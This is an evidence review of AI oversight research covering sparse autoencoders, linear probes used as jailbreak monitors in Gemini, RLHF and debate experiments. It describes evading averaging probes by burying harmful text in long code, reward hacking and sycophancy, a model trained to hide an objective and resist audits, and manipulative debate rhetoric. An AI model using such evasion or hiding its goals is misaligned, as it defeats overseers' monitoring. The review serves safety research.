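Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's investigation of how a language model writes rhymes, which used a close relative of SAEs. After the model had written a line ending in "grab it", but before it began the next line, one latent was active for words rhyming with "it" and another for "rabbit", the word it eventually used. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the activations. A probe for "rabbit" might have found the same thing, but someone would have had to think of testing for that word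 first.

The comparison with other ways of generating hypotheses is the strongest support for this view, although Movva led that study and is also a lead author of the position paper. *AuditBench* is evidence against the broad version, because SAEs hardly helped to find hidden behaviours, which is a clear case of discovering something unknown. The earlier finding that an ordinary probe could expose some of the same dataset faults as an SAE is also evidence against it.

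SAEs may have worked better on headlines than in audits because the headline researchers had engagement figures for every headline, which they could use to select a few latents from thousands and to check the resulting hypotheses. The auditing agent had only the latents that were active on 50 general questions, with nothing to indicate which ones mattered. The evidence for SAEs is therefore strongest where the concept is unknown but researchers can measure the outcome it is supposed to explain. Zhang and Wang also found that the most dominant latents tend to be the hardest to interpret, which makes browsing without such a measure even harder.

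Experiments also support treating discovery and control separately. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many prompts and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed. They rarely found a consistent change. Some latents help with an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, so removing one lowers the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of a different word in another. A researcher could describe such a latent correctly and show that it matters, yet have no stable direction to steer with. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these too usually varied in several directions.

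Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts. Detecting dangerous requests is one of these problems, and developers have started using probes for it.

### Linear probes as monitors

In early 2025, Smith and colleagues reported that linear probes had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and they expected that developers could use such probes for monitoring that takes little compute. Less than a year later, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier work, described probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google now runs probes of this kind in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

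Probes appeal to developers because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, which keeps costs low. Having a second language model read every request could double the cost of running the service if that model is comparably large. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports that probes also save memory. A small Llama model needed 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes with probes attached, compared with 8.0 to 22.8 when a separate guard model screened the requests. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), adds that developers can easily retrain probes or make them stricter, though a language model fine-tuned as a classifier can learn more complicated rules.

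Simple linear probes were not good enough for this job. One standard version gives each token a score and averages the scores over the prompt:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, w is the list of learned weights and n is the number of tokens. Suppose tokens in a harmful passage score 5, other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. A prompt with 80 harmful tokens and 20 others averages 3.8, so the probe flags it. If an attacker puts the same 80 tokens into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe doesn't flag the prompt.

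Kramár and colleagues fixed this by sliding a window of ten tokens along the text. In each window they calculate a weighted average of the token scores vⱼ, with weights αⱼ that the probe has learned to assign, and they keep the highest result:

score = max over windows of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

In the example, a window inside the harmful passage scores 5 no matter how much code surrounds it. The learned weights in this working tool come from the attention probe, which Kantamneni and colleagues had introduced in 2025 as a stronger baseline for their SAE comparison.

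Looking for the highest score creates a different risk, because a longer text offers more chances for something harmless to score highly. One probe that took the highest score of any single token missed none of the attacks in very long prompts, but it also flagged 44% of the harmless ones. The table compares the probe that the researchers selected with the linear probe that averages its scores and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to do the same job:

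| Type of error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks, several turns of conversation | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
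| Missed attacks, existing jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks, jailbreaks newly written by an AI | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. If a service received a million ordinary short prompts and 100 attacks, then at the rates in the table the selected probe would catch about 91 attacks and raise 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 80 would be real. This weighting suits a service with many innocent users, but under it a probe can miss 42% of one kind of attack and still have a low overall error.

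Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two methods: the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. One such combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking by error is less certain than the difference in cost. The language models cost more than ten thousand times as much as a probe alone.

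They also write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their own results its overall error is 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Elsewhere they call the performance comparable, which is fairer.

Deployment is good evidence that Google considers probes worth running. It is weaker evidence of how many attacks they stop, because the error rates come from test sets and the developers chose both the tests and the weighting. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. The production results don't contradict a 2025 score of 0.999 on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because the tasks and models differ, but they show that the score established little about performance against determined attackers.

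### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is in much wider use than either SAEs or probes. People compare pairs of answers written by a language model and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A common formula for the reward model is:

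P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward model learns the scores r_A and r_B. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the best fit makes A's score about 1 higher than B's.

The claim that RLHF helps language models follow instructions gained strong support quickly. In early 2022, OpenAI reported in its InstructGPT paper that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT brought the method to the public later that year. Checking whether a model follows an instruction takes no special skill, so millions of users could test the claim. Their experience couldn't show how much was due to RLHF rather than to the ordinary training on example answers that developers also use, but the controlled comparison had already given evidence that the combination worked. Training to follow instructions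 now works so well that Peng and colleagues give it as the reason prompting steers models better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do.

RLHF would also have to work where people cannot judge the answers, but no comparable evidence confirms that it does. The reward model learns from people's choices, not their reasons. If people choose answer A 73% of the time, it learns a reward difference of 1 in favour of A, whether A is correct and people can tell or A is wrong but sounds more convincing. In the second case, further training makes the language model more convincing instead of more accurate.

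Problems already appear on answers that people can read and understand. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which Movva and others used SAEs to find what predicts human choices in RLHF data. People chose toxic answers surprisingly often and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Developers can correct such preferences once they find them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* describes exploiting biases in reward models as a known issue in leading models that contributes to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Exploiting these biases is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward through errors in how the reward is measured instead of doing the intended task.

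The model from the auditing game is a more extreme case. It pursued a hidden objective and resisted attempts to expose it through conversation alone. Its creators trained it to do this, so it isn't evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. But it shows that a model can behave well in conversation while pursuing a different objective, and that satisfied users would be unlikely to notice.

RLHF trains models to win human approval, so we would expect users to approve of the answers whether or not they are right. More years of successful use would therefore add little evidence that RLHF works when people cannot judge the answers. A better test needs questions that the experimenters can answer reliably but the judges cannot, and researchers have used such questions to study debate.

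## Debate experiments with human judges

Experiments on debate with human judges measure how often the judges choose the right answer. The results range from no benefit to a gain of 28 percentage points. Differences in the evidence available to the judges probably explain much of this variation, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### The game and its central claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning, so it should learn to give answers it can defend when an opponent points out mistakes. After training, developers can therefore use the answers without running the debates.

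In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or compare every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the best objection.

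Counting problems show more exactly how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose a debater called Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can check whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to check them all. Alice therefore has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and her opponent Bob picks a half where her count is wrong:

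| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 primes in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge now checks one number, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. If she had said six, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge. Each round halves the range, so 20 rounds are enough for a million numbers.

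Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect players and a judge who can make only quick checks, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If the judge instead inspects one answer with no opponent to attack it, the judge can settle only questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

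Most questions do not divide so neatly, and human judges make mistakes. For ordinary questions, the proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting, and the one experiment in their paper used an image classifier as the judge. Later in 2018, the research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* asked whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception.

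### Why consultancy is an easy method to beat

Judges in these experiments usually choose between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system must defend the right answer about half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and the judge can ask it questions. Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, in which a person also rates a persuasive answer without hearing anyone argue against it.

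A judge who always believed such a consultant would be right 50% of the time, so a more persuasive consultant moves accuracy towards 50%, even if the judge would have done much better alone. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without helping the judge at all. Better results from debate also don't show that rebuttals are useful, because debate judges hear the case for both answers, while consultancy judges hear the case for only one.

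Double consultancy, in which the judge sees a case for each answer but the two consultants do not respond to each other, is a fairer comparison for debate than ordinary consultancy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested it with a language model as judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). On easier questions, debate led ordinary consultancy by 9.0 points and double consultancy by 0.3. On harder questions, the leads were 9.0 and 3.7 points. Most of the advantage over ordinary consultancy therefore came from hearing both sides, and at most a few points came from the exchange between them.

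### Two early experiments that found no benefit

The first tests with people used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, with questions that are hard to answer without reading the story carefully. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. They saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

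The workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments. So the quotations helped, and the arguments had no clear effect. This may be because workers took almost no extra time to read the arguments. The median worker took 57 seconds with them and 54 seconds without them, so workers must have skimmed the arguments or read them instead of the story. In a survey afterwards, a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments, and workers who reported reading them did no better than those who ignored them.

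Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments had failed because neither writer responded to the other, which made the experiment close to double consultancy. They tested this explanation within months in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), for which ten writers attacked the existing arguments and added quotations. The team also chose better judges, the top 16 of 32 people in a trial, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement.

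With quotations alone, the judges gave the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong answer 17.5% of the time. When they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, those figures were 72.2% and 20.7%. Otherwise they declined to answer. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges should answer only if they were at least 75% sure, the judges gave the right answer 66.7% of the time with quotations alone and 64.7% with the arguments as well. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. With 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the arguments, but judges gave slightly fewer right answers with them under both payment schemes.

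Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate does not help with reading comprehension, but left open whether it might help with highly technical questions. Their conclusion about reading comprehension did not hold for long.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In 2023, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues published *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which used the same kind of questions but never let the judge read the story. The debaters were people, many with experience of competitive debating, who had the full text and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, a significant difference, and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers also tried AI debaters, which were less skilled than the human ones. Accuracy was higher after debates and lower after consultancies when the debaters were human.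 This is what the premise predicts, because a skilled consultant can mislead a judge more easily when nobody is there to object.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their human judges, who also couldn't read the story, reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 60% for judges who had only the question and the two answers. This 28-point gain is the largest in the human studies.

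A judge who reads several quotations from a story learns about it even if he ignores the arguments. The one-turn experiment had already shown that quotations help by themselves. A comparison with unaided judges cannot separate the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments, and neither can a comparison with ordinary consultancy, where the consultant chooses quotations for one side only. The results are good evidence that debate can get useful information from a text to someone who can't read it, but weaker evidence that judges can tell which debater is lying.

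Samuel Bowman of New York University co-authored all four studies, and Ethan Perez co-authored the first and the last, so the change from negative to positive results was not a dispute between rival groups. People who knew why the early design might have failed could change it quickly, but because the studies share an author, they are not independent evidence.

### Claims about COVID-19

Unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, people supervising an AI system often already have opinions about its answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. They screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. The judges could ask questions in both formats,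 and they assessed the claim before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The final 10-point gap was statistically significant, but each person judged several claims, so the 448 sessions provide less evidence than they would with 448 different judges. Debate's lead was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptical judges, and the smaller lead was not significant. A test of the difference between these leads was also inconclusive, so the study doesn't establish that debate helps one group more.

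The small average change for consultancy hides two large ones. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for consultants who argued for the true answer and for the false one, and for judges who initially agreed or disagreed with them. Adding these up gives:

| Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| False | 230 | 61% | 37% |

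The consultants were therefore very persuasive, and the changes nearly cancel out only because the experimenters made the consultant wrong about half of the time. If q is the share of cases in which the consultant is right, then on these figures:

accuracy with consultancy = 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

Consultancy matches debate's 70% accuracy when q is about 0.7, and judges would have done better with consultancy than with debate if the consultant had been right more often than that. Debate's 10-point lead holds only for a consultant that is right about half the time. The calculation assumes that people would trust the consultant to the same degree however reliable it was, and they might well trust a reliable one more. Debate's most important advantage for oversight remains that nobody has to know beforehand how often the AI system is honest.

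### Little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 507 people in five experiments. They wrote pairs of true and false claims on ten subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D printing of organs and exascale computers. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who made three statements of up to 100 words each. Each person read one debate or took part in one consultancy, without using outside sources, and answered before and after.

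The main result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from only one of the five experiments, with 92 people. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, and the margin of error for a group this size is about ten points either way. This group also had more wrong answers to correct than the other four, which started between 50% and 52%.

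The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate finished 8.9 points ahead, but with two such small groups, that gap could easily arise by chance. The results for confidence are clearer. After consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy had not improved.

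Other data from the same study make a stronger case for debate. Two more groups, of 127 and 105 people, read a debate and answered alone before discussing the question with other people or with language models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second, though neither change was significant by itself after correction. Across all 324 people, including the original 92, accuracy rose from 48% before the debate to 59% after it, with 58 people switching from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. The benefit is therefore probably real, but closer to 10 points than to the 16 in the headline result.

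After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different statement on the same subject, to see whether they had learned something more general. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the earlier question. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

Combining judges' votes may improve accuracy more than letting them talk to each other. The researchers put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, which was right 62.5% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Discussion made judges more confident but no more accurate.

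The design may also have made lying harder than it would be in practice. The researchers required each debater to stay consistent with a general position, so the debater defending a false statement about American aviation policy also had to claim that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Without this requirement, the debater could have told a smaller lie. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

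### Manipulative rhetoric

In the same month, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters can win votes with style. Language models debated which of two suspects was guilty in four short detective stories. For each story, the researchers made one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulative technique. The techniques were repeating early information to anchor the judge's opinion, using logical fallacies, adding jargon, and being wordy. The side using the technique sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and chose a culprit.

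The researchers measured how far a technique moved the verdict towards the side using it:

shift = ½ × [P(A chosen when A uses it) − P(A chosen when B uses it)]

On average, using a technique shifted judges toward the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A shift of 8.6 points would mean, for example, that 58.6% of judges chose side A when A used the technique and 41.4% did when B used it. The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for wordiness, and none was significant on its own. The wordy versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their effect may have been legitimate.

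Liu and colleagues had selected the debates for their effect on language models. Six models judged every manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulative side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The average shift is therefore probably larger than these techniques would produce without selection. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever moves the judge, so the selected debates may fairly represent what training would eventually produce.

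A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote only the manipulative side's statements. In a real debate, the opponent could point out a fallacy or explain the jargon, and the central claim for debate is that opponents will expose such tricks. Participants who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, which suggests that pointing out a trick might help. But the researchers asked about manipulation only after the verdict, so participants may have been more likely to suspect the side they had already rejected.

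The study also had no consultancy group and no group of judges without debaters, so it can't show whether debate makes people more or less vulnerable to rhetoric. It does show that having an opponent is not enough to cancel the effect of style. Honest and dishonest debaters both gained from the techniques, so the effect makes verdicts less reliable without necessarily favouring lies.

Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was the same in every version of a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the four stories, and those two may have been easier. The two percentages also imply that judges did little better than guessing overall.

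### What could explain the different results

The table compares the studies that measured how much debate helped. The baseline is consultancy for Michael and colleagues' study, and judges without the debaters' arguments for the others.

| Study | Debaters | What the judge could see | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Paid writers | The story for 90 seconds, and quotations | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
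| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Paid writers | The story for up to 5 minutes, and quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled human debaters | Quotations only | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Quotations only | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Citations of sources | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, main result | Claude Opus 4.5 | Only the debaters' statements | 41.3% | 57.6% |

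Access to evidence fits this pattern best. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that debaters must be able to reveal evidence they cannot fake, since nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. In the studies by Michael and Khan, quotations gave the debaters such evidence and were the judges' only access to the story. Judges in the 2022 experiments could look at the story themselves, so the arguments had less to add.

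Carro's judges didn't have the evidence and couldn't look it up. In one debate, one side said that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other claimed that no such aircraft had ever worked reliably. A judge who has never heard of Concorde can't tell which debater is making things up. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief.

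Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the judge's access to the text. Between the 2022 experiments and Michael's, the researchers also brought in more skilled debaters, let them respond to each other directly, and changed the comparison from judging with quotations alone to consultancy, any of which could have contributed. The number of turns is a less likely cause, because adding counter-arguments in the two-turn experiment changed accuracy by less than a point, and the model judge in Arnesen, Rein and Michael's study did as well with one turn as with two.

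The evidence on whether more skilled debaters help judges is mixed. Judges did better with more skilled debaters in Michael's study and with more persuasive ones in Khan and colleagues' study. But in the two-turn experiment, two people who rated a sample of the arguments gave them more than 7 out of 10 on average and preferred those for the right answer. Carro's judges also finished with lower accuracy than Rahman's, even though Carro's debaters were a much newer model.

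Prior beliefs don't explain the differences consistently either. In Carro's main experiment, people who began with the wrong general view of a subject improved from 20% to 44%, so debate left most of them mistaken. Rahman's sceptical judges reached 69%, almost the same as the 71% for judges with mainstream views. Other differences between the studies could account for this. Rahman's judges took part in about nine debates each on average and could question the debaters, who cited sources, while Carro's read a single debate and couldn't ask questions.

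Separating these causes would require a new group of judges for every version of the experiment, which makes human studies much slower and more expensive than baseline tests of SAEs. Rahman and colleagues had to screen almost ten people for each judge they used, and Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people to get 507 usable responses. Each team understandably preferred a new design to repeating someone else's, so no human finding about debate has a close replication by an independent group.

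The most direct evidence on the premise that the truth is easier to defend than a lie is the direction in which people change their minds. If both were equally easy to defend, and equal numbers of people started out right and wrong, debates would correct about as many people as they misled. Carro's three groups started out almost evenly divided, and of those who changed their answers, 70% moved towards the truth and 30% towards the lie. So the truth had an advantage with these debaters and judges. None of the teams trained AI debaters against human judges, so the experiments can't show whether that advantage would survive training that rewards a debater for every judge it persuades.

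## Debate experiments with model judges and trained debaters

Since 2024, most experiments on debate have used language models as judges. Model judges let researchers test many more tasks and, in 2026, train debaters with reinforcement learning, as Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. The training studies seem to disagree, since debate kept the judge reliable in one study but the critic learned to exploit the judge in another.

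### Why models replaced people

Human judgments take a lot of time to collect. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used more than a thousand hours of annotators' time for the human part of the study. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) used only model judges, which let it compare six procedures on nine tasks, with about 5 million model calls. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

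Training requires even more verdicts, because the judge has to score every attempt. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about their team's work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far too many for a person to read. They expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. If they are right, developers would use model judges in practice, and not just as a cheaper substitute for people in experiments.

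Experiments with model judges still can't show how well people would judge the same debates. Khan and colleagues are useful here because they tried both kinds of judge on the same type of question:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both human and model judges. But its lead over consultancy was 10 points for human judges and 22 for the model, so a study with only model judges would have made consultancy look much worse than it was for people.

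In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. This is probably because chat models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. To correct it, they trained the judge further on human verdicts from earlier debate studies. Model judges can also favour longer arguments or whichever answer comes first, so Khan and colleagues set word limits and had the model judge each debate twice, once with the debaters in each order.

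Carro and colleagues found mixed results with model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Both models already knew most of the answers, while the human judges started near 50%, so the models had much less room to improve. Carro and colleagues also gave the models false beliefs to start from, but in most settings debate still didn't produce a gain comparable to that of the human judges.

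Panels of three to seven model judges did not significantly improve accuracy. When all the judges on a panel were the same model, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. On panels of different models, the reverse was true.

### Three experiments from 2024

Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge, as in the human experiments, and tested whether more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. They made debaters more persuasive without training them by using best-of-N sampling, in which a debater writes N versions of an argument and another model picks the one it considers most persuasive. This selection didn't use the correct answers. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did. Debate has to show this pattern if developers are going to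 reward debaters for winning.

Hiding the text from the judge gives the debaters an artificial advantage, since a future AI system would probably reason better than its judge, not just have more information. Kenton and colleagues therefore added mathematics, science, logic and image questions for which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and models of equal or lower ability judged.

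Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant must argue for a wrong answer half the time. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on the hidden-text tasks for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On the text questions where nothing was hidden, it helped GPT-3.5 and had no clear effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Even on the hidden-text tasks, judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

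Kenton and colleagues also tested AI systems that argue for the answer they prefer, which is closer to real use. The consultant preferred the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and the judge believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones, so overall accuracy was about the same or lower with debate. Debate may still be worth using for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake.

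Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters to win, which neither of these studies did. They used Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters and debates about stories hidden from the judge. The debater wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and the researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in that side after each one. They then trained the debater to favor the speech with the higher estimate. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the training signal did not use correct answers. Training consultants brought no such improvement.

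The researchers assigned the sides in these debates, so the model practised defending wrong answers as often as right ones. The experiment could show better verdicts, but it couldn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate, because that would require letting the model choose which answer to defend.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested a format in which debate does help a weaker judge assess a stronger model's answers. A strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A copy of the proposer, the critic, writes an assessment of the solution, agreeing or disagreeing with reasons. A weaker judge sees the task and both texts, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own solution and there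 is no critic. Neither version requires a model to defend an answer it would mark as wrong, so this consultancy version is a fairer comparison for debate than ordinary consultancy.

They scored the judges with macro-F1, because a judge who approves everything can have a respectable accuracy. For correct solutions, the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN the number of correct solutions it rejects. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for wrong solutions. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 120/160 = 0.75 for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

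Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five debater-judge pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the three gains fell from 14 points to 7 when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic can tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone. They say the judge must also check the critic's claims, for example by working through a counterexample, instead of summarising both sides and choosing one.

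Both were true in the three pairings that improved. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and found that these judges checked less when there was a critic. With gpt-oss models, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of these transcripts under consultancy and in 16% to 31% under debate.

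The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings. There are ten ways to choose three pairings out of five, so a property unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking exactly these three at the top. The researchers also compared more than one possible explanation, which makes a chance match more likely. In every pairing, both parts of the condition held or both failed, so the results can't show whether both are necessary. Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis that fits their data.

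In June they added mathematics in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. Debate now beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and models. Their results also include a simpler baseline in which the judge sees only the solution, with nobody defending or criticising it:

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
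| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
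| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The three original gains are about as large against this baseline, but the new ones shrink. With the larger Qwen models, debate's lead in mathematics falls from 15.5 points to 4.9. With gpt-oss the lead disappears, because hearing the proposer defend its solution had made the judge worse. The maths results therefore reflect the harm done by consultancy more than the value of a critic.

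A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject in balanced numbers, which could make debate look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy still rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points for the three original pairings. The commenter also argued that a critic who is free to agree is just part of a more elaborate grading system, so the experiment doesn't test debate between opponents. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format isn't adversarial.

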